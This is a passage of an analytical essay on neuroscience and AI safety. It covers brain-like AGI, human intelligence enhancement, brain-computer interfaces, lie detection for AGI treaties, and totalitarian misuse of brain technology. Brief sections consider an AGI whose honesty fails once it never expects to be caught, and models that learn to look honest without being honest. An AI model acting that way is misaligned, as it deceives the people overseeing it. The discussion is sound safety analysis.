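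Of the three, interpretability has the strongest case for helping safety more than it speeds up AGI. It works on the systems companies are building now and doesn't require anyone to discover how the cortex learns. The evidence for the other two is thin. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, many of the proposals it reviews were still at an early stage in 2024 and existed mainly in white papers, blog posts and short talks.

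### If AGI grows out of language models

The case for studying the steering system is much weaker if LLMs lead to AGI. Asterisk's essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, concedes that we would then learn little about AI safety from his model of the brain.

Byrnes doubts that LLMs will reach AGI. In January 2026 he argued that they were far from being able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He guessed that superintelligent brain-like AGI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, but said it could come earlier or later than that. OpenAI's figures show that LLM agents have kept improving at long research tasks since then, so a plateau looks less likely than it did.

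He also argues that we would learn little about brain-like AGI from success in aligning LLMs. LLMs get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, which he thinks is also why they mostly follow instructions sensibly. A brain-like AGI would learn mainly by pursuing rewards, so it would not inherit that behavior. His latest revision therefore adds reward function design to the research programmes he recommends, alongside the study of human social instincts.

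Some of this could be useful for LLMs too. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay pointed out that developers increasingly train LLMs by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on another LLM's interpretation of written principles. Developers also need to know which rewards produce honesty and which merely teach a model to look honest. Byrnes's reply, judging by the title of a July 2026 essay in his list of posts, is that LLMs are still mostly powered by imitation. Even if rewards become more important, developers who can write their principles in English may not need a wiring diagram of a vole's brain.

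The success of LLMs reduces the harm from brain research as well as the benefit. So the main comparison is between benefit and harm in a world where AGI does turn out to be brain-like. Suppose that in such a world neuroscience supplied half of all progress toward AGI, an invented figure far above djbinder's estimate of 3%. Marblestone and Payne's $150 million is about 10% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, so it would bring AGI closer by

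50% × 10% × 365 days ≈ 18 days.

If a year of alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing 18 days raises it by about 0.05 points. The maps would have to lower the risk by more than that to be worth making. That seems easy for the first complete maps of mammalian reward circuits to achieve, but the 18-day figure holds only if the maps would speed up AGI no more than other neuroscience does for the same money. A lucky discovery about learning could bring AGI forward by far more than 18 days.

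### Could knowledge of drives help manipulators?

A good account of human social drives would also describe how to exploit them. Byrnes thinks people have an innate drive to have others think well of them, which leads to pride and honesty but also to status-seeking. A company that knew exactly what triggers this drive could build a chatbot that was very hard to stop using. A careless developer could also give an AI the drives behind spite or dominance.

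Companies can already find what keeps people hooked by testing thousands of variations, so knowledge of the circuits might add little to a chatbot's power over its users. It would do more to improve drugs and implants, which act on the brain directly. Asterisk's essay links the steering system to addiction and depression, and Marblestone and Payne expect their maps to help companies develop drugs that target the hypothalamus. Steering research therefore also spills over into brain manipulation, which Byrnes's argument about order leaves out. Publishing general principles of reward design would carry less of this risk than publishing a detailed map of human circuits.

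### Would human drives be safe in something very powerful?

Humans are an odd model for a safe AI, since we fight wars, favour people like ourselves and are easy to manipulate. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* acknowledges these flaws, and recommends copying selected features of the brain and leaving out the known flaws. Byrnes agrees, and would omit drives such as jealousy if he could. He admits this might backfire, because a sense of fairness may grow out of the same reactions as jealousy.

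By July 2026 he had a more detailed account of what could go wrong. He would want to include a drive that rewards the AGI for other people's happiness. If nothing balanced this drive in a very powerful AGI, everyone could end up strapped to a table on a heroin drip. He would balance it with the drive for approval, which in people can grow into pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes. The AGI would also have to apply these drives to the right beings, since one that cared about teddy bears might spend resources on them that people needed.

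The hardest question is whether an AGI's pride in honesty would last if it became much more powerful than people. Byrnes noticed that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught. An AGI far more capable than everyone around it might never expect to get caught, so the same drive might not restrain it. But he also worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, and he will say unpopular things when he is sure they are true. He concludes that such motives can hold up even under extreme differences in power, but only if the designers set them up correctly, and he doesn't yet know how to do that.

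Human history doesn't settle the question, because some rulers with few checks on their power have stayed fairly sane and many others have not. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years, as one who did. Even the most powerful ruler needed soldiers, officials and food that other people grew, while a superintelligence might eventually need nobody.

Byrnes currently favours building an AGI with some human-like social drives and a strong love of truth. It would have read-only access to books and websites, and it would not act on its own but would advise people on how to protect the world from dangerous AI. He expects this plan to fail, and prefers it only because the alternatives he can think of seem worse.

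## Would enhancing or reading human minds before AGI help?

Smarter people would probably handle AGI better, but the methods most likely to produce them take decades, so they would help only if AI progress stalled or governments held it back for about that long. Merging people with AI looks less promising, because people would still think slowly even if they could exchange data with a machine quickly. Reliable lie detection might help rivals trust each other's promises about AGI, but today's brain scans are far too easy to fool.

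### Why smarter people might succeed

In The Conversation, Bostrom argues for "competent humans first" through a combination of genetic engineering and better institutions, which he hopes would raise humanity's collective wisdom as well as its intelligence. He doesn't expect enhanced people to keep up with machines, since computers can ultimately process far more information than any brain. He wants enhanced people in charge when machines overtake us, even though their work would bring that day closer. The earlier arrival of AGI could add more risk than enhancement removes. If a year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk, enhancement that brought AGI forward by five years would have to remove more than five points in other ways to reduce the overall risk.

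Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want enhancement and a halt to AI development together, so they would not make that trade. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say alignment is solvable in principle, but they think today's researchers can't tell a real solution from a false one. Alchemists had the same trouble with turning lead into gold. People can usually learn from such mistakes without much harm, but a mistake about superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

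Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps smarter than Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves. They cite general relativity, which Einstein worked out from slight evidence, decades before satellite clocks showed its effects. But the example is selective, because Einstein also spent his last three decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Even he lacked the reliable sense of being right that they are looking for. People smarter than Einstein might have it, but there is nobody to test this on.

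Many AI researchers would rather have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best humans can't solve would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. An enhanced person would have the same kind of brain and emotions as the rest of us. That person also couldn't be copied a thousand times or run at five times normal speed, so enhancement avoids some of the dangers of emulation.

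In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement, makes a more general argument. He asks whether making people less intelligent would lower the risk from AGI. If it wouldn't, and making them more intelligent wouldn't either, then today's level would have to be exactly the best one, which seems an unlikely coincidence. Bostrom helped devise this "reversal test". One reply is that today's level may be special because laws and customs have adapted to people as they are. The institutions that now restrain dangerous research might not keep up with a sudden increase in the number of geniuses.

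### Four ways to make people smarter

The table gives the gains supporters hope for, except the low figure for embryo selection, which comes from independent researchers. The first two dates assume that children start doing research at about age 22.

| Method | Hoped-for gain | Main obstacle | When it might matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among IVF embryos | 3 to 7 IQ points, with ten embryos | Genetic scores predict intelligence poorly | About 2050 |
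| Building an embryo with many favourable genes | 50 IQ points or more | Making the altered cell develop normally | Late 2050s |
| Editing genes in adult brains | 30 to 45 IQ points at most | Reaching enough brain cells safely | Unknown, probably decades |
| Brain implants | Unknown | Too few connections, and damage to neurons | Unknown, probably decades |

Parents can already buy the first of these, embryo selection. A laboratory reads the DNA of each embryo from an IVF cycle and combines the small effects of many genetic variants into a score, which the parents can use to choose an embryo to implant. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) describes the latest product from Nucleus Genomics, a startup that claims a gap of 14 IQ points between the highest and lowest scorers among ten embryos. Choosing the highest scorer instead of an average embryo would gain half that, about 7 points.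 In *Cell* in 2019, researchers estimated the gain at about 3 points.

There are good reasons to distrust the higher figure. The US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus's evidence did not show it could pick out the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, the main American body for fertility doctors concluded that doctors shouldn't yet use this kind of screening.

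Even a small average gain in IQ would greatly increase the number of people with exceptional scores. If IQ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, about 1 person in 740 scores above 145. Adding 7 points to everyone's score would make such people about four times as common, and adding 3 points about twice as common. But only children whose parents chose their embryos by intelligence would gain, so the effect on the world's supply of researchers would be small for a long time.

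Benson-Tilsen wants something much stronger. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that chance would produce about once in a trillion births. He thinks the way to get there is to build a cell with a great many favourable variants, by editing stem cells or by repeatedly making new combinations of genes in a dish and keeping the best. He calculates the gain by multiplying how far the team pushes the genetic score by how well the score tracks intelligence. With a push of ten standard deviations and a correlation of one third,

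10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations ≈ 50 IQ points.

This assumes that the correlation holds for combinations of genes far outside any found in living people. The correlation may be too high even for ordinary people, because some variants predict intelligence partly through the homes that parents with those variants provide. Nobody yet knows how to reset the chemical marks on such a cell's DNA so that it develops into a healthy baby, which he considers the main bottleneck.

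In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), one participant guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make this technically possible in five to ten years. Another expects it to take about 50 years, because cautious doctors would wait for one lightly modified generation to grow up before modifying the next more heavily. The longer estimate seems more realistic for anything that many parents would accept.

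Enhancing adults would avoid waiting for children to grow up. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a 2023 essay, proposes editing genes in a living person's brain. But many of the relevant genes act during childhood, and edits would reach only some of the cells. Editing tools can also damage DNA.

In a *FAQ* from 2026, Benson-Tilsen argues that methods for enhancing adults could easily take as long as genetic ones. Geneticists can compare the DNA and abilities of living people, whereas someone testing a new brain treatment might wait a year for a single result. Animals are little help, since there is no good way to tell whether a mouse has improved at human kinds of thinking. He concedes that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might go faster, and says he would probably join it.

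### Whose work would they speed up?

Many enhanced people would presumably want to build AGI. Defenders of emulation argue that faster thinking favours theory, and that alignment depends heavily on theory. Benson-Tilsen, listing objections to his own project in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, points out that AGI may depend on new theory too. Enhancement could therefore speed up the kind of AI research that is hardest to regulate.

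Alignment research may also gain less from extra talent than AI development would. AI developers can try an idea, see at once whether the system improves, and combine it with other people's ideas. Alignment researchers often learn only that an approach cannot work, and newcomers have to understand the earlier failures before they can usefully look elsewhere. So a large number of fairly smart people would help AI development more than alignment, which might need a few extraordinary people. This counts against embryo selection, which for the foreseeable future would mostly produce people who are slightly smarter than they would otherwise have been.

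Benson-Tilsen still thinks the balance favours enhancement. Building something that works safely takes more understanding than building something destructive, and foresight matters more than trial and error when a problem allows only one attempt. He also hopes that smarter leaders of AI companies would see the danger and stop. Today's AI researchers would find it harder to carry on if a large group of obviously more able people said that AGI was too dangerous.

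One reader objects that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, but almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI (the mathematician Terence Tao, for example, does not). The reader concludes that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with "strategic competence", meaning the ability to see which problems matter most. That may be right, but the reader assumes that any clever person who considered the risk would think it large. Some of those millions have surely considered it and disagreed. Benson-Tilsen's hope about company leaders relies on the same assumption.

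Intelligence is not the same as wisdom. Benson-Tilsen compares enhancement that raises only IQ to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. He responds to this concern by arguing that good judgement depends partly on thinking well, and that if enough people are enhanced, some will happen to be wise too. The second point is more convincing than the first, but it requires enhancement on a large scale.

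It also requires wide access. He argues that if everybody can use the technology, the majority will be better able to restrain the few who build dangerous things, whereas a small enhanced group might escape control. He admits that the earliest users could form a close community that shares mistakes and persuades everyone else to trust it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a power grab too. They would start with people who are already visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution. That could work for adults, but nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic, so the safeguard is least useful for the genetic methods, which have the clearest route to large gains.

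### Why enhancement needs a halt to AI

Yudkowsky and Soares say that human enhancement cannot run alongside AI development. They think even researchers well beyond Einstein's level would probably need years or decades to solve alignment, and could not do it while racing companies that ignored the problem. Their supplement therefore makes shutting down frontier AI development the first step, and they invite people who dislike human enhancement to support the shutdown anyway. They present enhancement as the most promising of several uses of the time gained. Whether governments could enforce a shutdown for that long is a separate question.

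Carl Shulman has a similar view of the timing but doesn't call for a halt. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), he accepts that large-scale enhancement before AGI could help with alignment, but he expects very little of it in time. Benson-Tilsen agrees that genetic methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. He doubts that anyone should be confident that it will, because, like Byrnes, he thinks most of AI systems' abilities come from imitation.

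He also asks what a halt would be for. A pause that nobody uses to find a lasting solution only postpones the danger, so getting a solution one year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last one year longer. To show that this matters even if AGI is probably near, he supposes a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives and kills everyone. If enhanced people would make the world safe after 50 years, and extra funding cut that to 40, the gain would be

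0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 12.9% − 7.7% ≈ 5 percentage points.

With a yearly chance of 10%, the gain falls to about one point. Both figures assume that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If they had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the gains would be 0.5 and 0.1 points, both less than the one point guessed for a single year of alignment research. The case for enhancement is much stronger during a long halt, when the yearly risk is low and children have time to grow up. But a halt would also be a bad time to produce many brilliant theorists who might work on AGI in secret.

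### Merging with AI

Some people hope that humans could avoid losing control to AI by becoming part of it. Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, has argued since 2017 that the slow connection between brains and computers holds people back, especially how slowly they can get their thoughts out. On this view, a faster connection would let humans share in what AI can do.

A newer company, Merge Labs, has a similar aim. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* describes the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" through devices that exchange much more data per second with the brain. OpenAI argues that technology becomes more useful each time people can express what they want more directly. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, Altman co-founded the company, which hopes to avoid surgery and is still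 in early research.

Today's implants transmit less than ordinary speech does. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits per second in 2024 by moving a cursor to targets on a grid, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. For text, a rough conversion is possible because English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. At six characters a word, including the space, ordinary conversation carries

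160 words a minute × 6 characters × 1 bit ÷ 60 seconds = 16 bits per second.

| Method | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant decoding imagined handwriting (2021) | 15 | 1.5 |
| Implant decoding attempted speech, 97.5% of words correct (2024) | 32 | 3 |
| Implant decoding attempted speech, about 76% of words correct (2023) | 62 | 6, before allowing for errors |
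| Ordinary typing | 50 | 5 |
| Conversation | 160 | 16 |

These implants are a great achievement for people who cannot speak or move. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) reports that such patients have gone from spelling out single letters to producing conversational text and natural-sounding speech. A healthy person would gain nothing by using one of these implants instead of talking.

Future implants will be faster, but communication speed may not be the real limit. Suppose someone supervising an AI takes 5 seconds to read each question, 25 seconds to think about it and 5 seconds to answer. An implant that made reading and answering instantaneous would cut the total from 35 seconds to 25, so the supervisor would work 1.4 times as fast, while the AI might be thousands of times faster. Shulman makes the same point about thinking speed. He adds that an AGI trying to help will understand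 spoken instructions very well, and that nobody should let an AGI they distrust write to their brain.

Getting knowledge into the brain is harder than getting words out. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a screen already sends text to the brain very efficiently. An implant that taught someone chemistry would have to fit the new knowledge into the person's existing beliefs, and neuroscientists are a long way from knowing how the brain stores beliefs. If they partly worked this out, AI developers might use the discovery first. Yudkowsky and Soares compare merging with AI to building a cyborg horse to compete with the Model T, which may be possible but not by the time the car goes on sale.

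Supporters of merging have had doubts about the timing too. Jed McCaleb, Astera's co-founder, argued in *We have to Upgrade* (2023) that humans have no good future unless they become superintelligent. He guessed that this would take about 15 years, and that people would lose control of AI in about six. One reader thought 15 years was almost certainly too short, because even a method that already worked on chimpanzees would need about that long to get through human trials. McCaleb wanted more work on implants to close the gap, but his more recent funding for brain-inspired AGI could widen it by bringing AGI closer.

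Shulman expects that human-machine combinations could keep up with AGI for only a few weeks or months before the human part stopped contributing. If he is right, the benefit of implants would have to come from helping people make better decisions while the first AGI is being built. Giving those people better screens or making sure they are well rested might help nearly as much.

### Checking promises about AGI

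Two governments might both prefer to stop short of superintelligence, yet each might race because it suspects the other of running a secret project that inspectors would struggle to find. Shulman suggests that brain-reading technology might let the leaders of the United States and China check each other's honesty about an AGI treaty. Each leader could answer questions from the other side's examiners, such as whether they knew of any hidden project, while a device measured their brain activity. The test that *Cause Area* proposes for buyers of AI chips could work in the same way, without coercion, because a buyer who refused would just not get the chips.

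Researchers have tested brain-based lie detection mostly with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. In 2005, Kozel and colleagues told volunteers to take either a ring or a watch and then deny having taken anything. Their method identified the stolen object for 28 of 31 people, or 90%. The task was fairly easy, because with only two possible objects, guessing would have been right half the time.

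The results were much worse when some of the volunteers were innocent. In a 2009 experiment by Kozel and colleagues, some people destroyed evidence in a staged act of sabotage and others did not. The scans correctly identified all nine saboteurs, but only five of the fifteen innocent people. Liars can also evade detection. Ganis and colleagues (2011) asked people to hide that they recognised their own date of birth, and the scans detected every one. When the same people made tiny, unseen movements of their fingers and toes in response to other dates, the scans detected only a third.

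Even a much better test would work poorly for screening chip buyers. Suppose it is right about 90% of liars and 90% of honest people, and 10 of 1,000 buyers are lying. It would flag 9 of the liars but also 99 honest buyers, so only one in twelve flagged buyers would be lying. A seller could investigate just the flagged buyers more closely, which would still be easier than investigating all 1,000. But the one liar who passed might be the one planning to build a dangerous AGI, and that buyer would have a strong reason to practise beating the test.

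A treaty would be harder still. If examiners gave the same test to 50 honest officials, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one would fail, and a government that wanted to leave the treaty could use that as an excuse. A leader might also pass because subordinates had hidden a project from them, or make a sincere promise and break it two years later. In the experiments, researchers asked people about things they had already done, which are easier to check than what they will do.

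*Cause Area* estimated in 2022 that, with concerted effort, brain technologies then in development could become useful for AI safety in 10 to 20 years (2032 to 2042). That overlaps with djbinder's range for AGI, so lie detection has a better chance of arriving in time than genetic enhancement does. Even an imperfect lie detector would be useful, provided that governments treated a failed test as a reason to inspect a data centre and not as proof of cheating. But it would have to work on trained and determined liars, and a secret police force could also use a device that good.

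## What are the risks if brain manipulation matures before AGI?

The worst case is a dictatorship that uses brain technology to stop anyone, including its own officials, from turning against it. A less dramatic danger is that people buy a brain device for good reasons and it gradually changes what they care about. Either could leave humanity less able to decide sensibly about AGI. Today's devices can shift mood and motivation in some people, but nobody has shown that they can create a belief or loyalty. Crude loyalty tests for a few thousand officials could arrive much sooner than control over a whole population.

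### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Totalitarian governments try to remake their people as well as rule them. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), concludes that such governments were not bound to be short-lived. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and it was foreign armies that destroyed Nazi Germany. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their hold on power was very secure even while they starved millions of people.

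The Soviet and Chinese systems softened because of the leaders who came after Stalin and Mao. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union collapsed. Caplan thinks new leaders relaxed the system mainly because free countries existed alongside it. Senior officials could see that people in those countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, as communist Albania did, but then it falls behind its rivals.

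| How a regime might end | Example | What brain technology might change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign armies defeat it | Nazi Germany | Little |
| The population revolts | Romania in 1989 | Drugs or stimulation might suppress anger, if most people received them |
| A new leader relaxes the system | The Soviet Union after Stalin, China after Mao | Tests might keep secret sceptics out of senior posts |
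| Officials lose faith | The Soviet Union in the 1980s | Tests might expose doubt, and stimulation might prevent it |

Caplan doubts that better cameras and microphones would make totalitarian regimes last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from party members who hid their doubts, and brain scans might identify such people. Future psychiatric drugs might also make people docile without making them much less productive. In a 2005 preview of the chapter on Econlib, he wrote that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". One reader replied that democracies are very good at succession, which suggests that brain technology could remove one of their main advantages over dictatorships.

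Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease and rises to 25% if only one is left. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower because few long-lasting regimes would be perpetual. But Caplan's estimate only requires the regime to last 1,000 years, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

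### Rafferty's argument about implants

Jack Rafferty, co-founder of the charity LEEP, thinks brain-computer interfaces make the danger larger and more immediate. He first argued this in *A new x-risk factor* (August 2020) and then in a journal article, Rafferty (2021).

His first step concerns devices that read the brain. A careful dissident can hide his opinions from an informer, but perhaps not from a device that records how he feels when he sees the leader's face. Companies would have commercial reasons to collect such recordings, and governments could demand them.

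Another risk is that governments could use brain implants to control people. A government could reward loyal thoughts with pleasure, punish disloyal ones with pain or fear, or suppress anger altogether. It could also put an implant in a captured rebel and make him lead the police to his friends. Crackdowns today can provoke riots and reduce support for a regime. Rafferty expects that a government that controlled everyone's implants would avoid this backlash.

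He argues that such a regime would not need to rule the world. In Caplan's account, dictators are safest when no free countries remain for their subjects to envy, but people with the implants could see a better life abroad and not be tempted by it. Nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Since the technology would help dictators survive, ordinary authoritarian governments would also have a strong reason to become totalitarian.

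Countries sometimes move from democracy to dictatorship, and sometimes back. If brain technology made dictatorships permanent, democracies would still collapse from time to time, until eventually none were left.

The journal article gives no probability for any of these steps. A rough calculation suggests that the ratchet would be slow. Rafferty says democracies have rarely lasted more than a few centuries, so suppose the average is 200 years. The chance that a given democracy falls within 20 years is then

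1 − e^(−20/200) ≈ 10%.

If ten free powers each fall independently, the chance that all ten fall in that time is less than one in a billion. A war or depression could bring down several at once, so the true chance is higher, but it would still probably take centuries for all of them to fall. If AGI arrives within 20 years, as djbinder expects, the more urgent problem is that existing dictatorships could become permanent before then.

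The ratchet also depends on the technology making only dictatorships more stable. A democracy could ask its generals to show, under a reliable brain scan, that they would refuse to join a coup. That would be intrusive, but it could make free governments last longer too.

Rafferty's dictatorship is also vulnerable because somebody has to operate the implants. If the dictator has one, its operators can control him, and if he doesn't, he or his successor can still change his mind. A small group that seized the control centre would take over the whole population at once, which might make palace coups more tempting. "Immortal" is therefore too strong a word for the regime, although its people might still never be free.

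### Testing officials instead of controlling everyone

Caplan's version of the danger needs much less technology than Rafferty's. A ruling party that wants to solve its succession problem only has to examine the people who might reach the top. It could also tolerate an inaccurate test. Brain-based lie detection would be awkward for an AI treaty partly because it wrongly flags so many honest people as liars, but a party that already purges its members on suspicion might not mind those errors.

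Suppose a test catches 90% of sceptics and wrongly flags 10% of loyal officials, and an official has to pass five of them on the way up. If the errors are independent, 59% of loyal officials get through but only one sceptic in 100,000. Sceptics could learn to cheat. If they beat each test two times in three, as the volunteers in Ganis's experiment did,

(2/3)⁵ ≈ 13%

of sceptics would pass all five tests. That is still less than a quarter of the rate for loyal officials.

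Asking such questions doesn't require an implant. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, described an early-stage programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aims to find people who need help. Researchers show a veteran two phrases, such as "I" and "am suicidal", and look for a brain signal that indicates whether the veteran thinks they belong together. A party could try the same method with phrases about the leader, though nobody knows how well it would work on a frightened official who had practised for the test.

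Still, a test can find only existing doubts. Caplan concedes that perhaps nobody could have foreseen Khrushchev's break with Stalinism. Officials who were sincere at 40 may lose faith at 60, once they have real power and can see how badly the country is doing. The party would have to keep testing its leader in office, and few dictators would agree to that.

### Changes nobody intended

People's values could shift even without a dictator forcing the change. *Cause Area* gives the example of a device that raises people's earnings but makes them slightly less empathetic. Buyers would notice the extra money much sooner than the lost empathy. People who went without the device might lose jobs and promotions to its users. Users who had come to care less about others might not mind the change, even if they would have rejected it beforehand.

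The effect could be strongest among the people who make important decisions. In a made-up example, if 10% of adults used the device and it made them three times as likely as other adults to reach a senior job, they would hold a quarter of senior jobs. AI companies employ many ambitious people who like new technology, so their staff might be among the first buyers. Someone who cares a little less about strangers might accept a little more risk on their behalf, for example by releasing an AGI without testing it properly.

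Devices that stimulate pleasure directly could also leave people too contented to object when a company or government does something reckless, even if the devices are less destructive than heroin. Cvitkovic uses "wireheading" to mean manipulating the brain's pleasure or motivation systems directly, usually harmfully, and counts drug addiction as an example. The worry is about devices that detach pleasure from what is happening in a person's life, so it doesn't extend to treatments that lift depression, which might well produce more careful voters and better researchers.

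An unintended change in users' values may be easier to reverse than a dictatorship, because scientists can study users and newspapers can report what they find. This scrutiny works best if researchers measure empathy, honesty and attitudes to risk before a device becomes popular, since trials that measure only symptoms would miss a shift in values.

Another reason a totalitarian government would probably handle AGI badly is that people under such regimes are afraid to pass on bad news, as Caplan points out. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, but he also developed nuclear weapons very quickly by making them his top priority. A similar government might build AGI quickly and never hear from the engineers who knew it was unsafe. Implants that punished doubt would make this worse, since an engineer might stop noticing problems that were painful to think about.

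### What stimulation and drugs can change now

Deep brain stimulation can have striking effects on mood. Farahany describes a woman with depression so severe that she called herself terminally ill. Every other treatment had failed. Her doctors identified the pattern of brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and implanted a device that interrupts it whenever it appears. She now has a normal range of emotions. Farahany asks whether doctors could interrupt other kinds of thoughts in the same way.

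One patient cannot show how often this would work. In a trial published in 2017, Holtzheimer and colleagues tested an older, continuous form of stimulation on 90 people with depression. After six months, 20% of those receiving stimulation had improved substantially, compared with 17% of those whose implants were switched off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A device that often fails to help patients who want treatment is a long way from one that could control people against their will.

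Focused ultrasound reaches deep parts of the brain without surgery by sending sound waves through the skull to a target a few millimetres across. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity* (Yaakub, Eraifej, Bault and colleagues, 2025), researchers aimed it at a small region involved in reward. According to a 2026 review, *Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation as an Emerging Treatment for Substance use Disorder*, the stimulation changed how 26 healthy people learned from rewards and how their brains responded to them. This is direct evidence that a device outside the head can influence motivation, though it doesn't show that anyone wanted something new.

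The effects seem to fade quickly. Another 2026 review, *Depression in neurodegenerative disease*, describes a trial in which 19 people with depression received either real or sham ultrasound. After 24 hours, the real-treatment group had improved by about one standard deviation more than the sham group, which is a large effect. After seven days there was no clear difference. The size of the effect is very uncertain with so few patients, but a government would presumably have to repeat the treatment often.

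| Method | People studied | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive brain implant | 1 with severe depression | Normal range of emotions returned, with no comparison group |
| Continuous deep brain stimulation | 90 with depression | 20% improved, against 17% with the device off |
| Ultrasound aimed at a reward region | 26 healthy people | Response to rewards and learning from them |
| Ultrasound for depression | 19 with depression | Large improvement at 24 hours, no clear difference at seven days |
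| Dopamine-like drugs | 3,090 with Parkinson's disease | Compulsive behaviour in 17% of users, against 7% of others |

Drugs provide the clearest evidence of unintended changes in what people want. Some widely prescribed drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients and found that 17% of those taking these drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of the rest. The researchers did not assign the drugs at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

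None of these studies gave anyone a new political belief. Rafferty relies heavily on work from the 1960s in which stimulation triggered or suppressed emotions, but making someone feel calm is much easier than making them feel loyal to a particular party. To punish a disloyal thought, a device would have to recognise it. Farahany explains that brains differ so much in how they process the same song that researchers hope to use these differences as passwords. A government might therefore have to train its software separately on each citizen, and keep updating it as people learned new ways to think about the same thing.

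The failure of MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, is a reason for further doubt. The programme began in 1953 and tested LSD, hypnosis and other methods, often on people who did not know they were in an experiment. *Cause Area* repeats a report that the CIA bought the world's entire supply of LSD. MKUltra harmed many people but found no reliable way to control behaviour or make people tell the truth, though the record is incomplete because the CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973. The programme does show that a democratic government was willing to attempt mind control. Its failure is weaker evidence about future devices that can measure their effects and adjust, because the CIA's scientists had no way to see what was happening inside a subject's brain.

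Rafferty thinks dangerous devices are likely this century. He cites surveys, including one from 2011, and reports that 86% of researchers in the field expected brain-computer interfaces to be on the market in the near future. Cvitkovic found the 2011 survey's questions too vague to be informative. A headset that moves a cursor would count as a brain-computer interface, but it couldn't be used to enforce loyalty.

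### Does slow adoption leave time to respond?

Cvitkovic thinks brain technology is less dangerous than AGI mainly because "no foreseeable neurotechnology is agentic or contagious". An implant doesn't pursue its own plans, as an AGI might, or infect the world in weeks, as an engineered virus might. Somebody has to make each device and put it in or on a person, so any harm would spread only as fast as adoption, which usually takes decades.

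This argument is strong when applied to expensive implants in a free country, but weaker for anything people can make at home. By 2012, enthusiasts were buying kits for sending weak electric currents through their heads. Cvitkovic warns that gene therapies and similar treatments could also spread quickly, because an amateur with mail-order equipment might copy them from a scientific paper.

Coercion removes some of the delays but not all of them. A dictatorship doesn't need to persuade customers or regulators, but it still needs surgeons. Suppose it has 2,000 of them, and each implants two people a day for 250 days a year. They would implant

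2,000 × 2 × 250 = 1 million people a year,

so a country of 100 million would take a century. Surgical robots could cut that a great deal, but other governments and the country's own people would probably notice long before the job was finished. The same surgeons could implant 10,000 senior officials in three days. Pills and ultrasound don't need surgeons at all.

Time also helps only if people can use it to fight back. In a free country, an injured user can sue the manufacturer, and voters can demand a ban. A prisoner can do neither, and a device that worked as Rafferty fears would remove the wish to complain. Foreign governments could still impose sanctions or refuse to sell parts, but Rafferty points out that implants need no rare material comparable to enriched uranium, and that governments could take apart consumer devices and copy them.

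Competition can also spread a technology that doesn't spread by itself. If one dictator used loyalty tests and survived an attempted coup, other dictators would want the tests too. Cvitkovic's argument therefore shows that a sudden worldwide catastrophe is unlikely, but not that a government would be slow to use the technology on people it already controls.

This affects how much risk a delay to AGI would add. Spread evenly over 1,000 years, Caplan's 5% is 0.005% a year, a hundredth of the hypothetical 0.5% used earlier to illustrate the danger of waiting. The true number could be well above his average, because his figure covers only a world government and the yearly risk would surely rise once the technology worked. But anyone who wants to rush AGI because of brain manipulation would have to explain why the danger over the next few decades is so much greater than Caplan thought.

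### Laws on mental privacy

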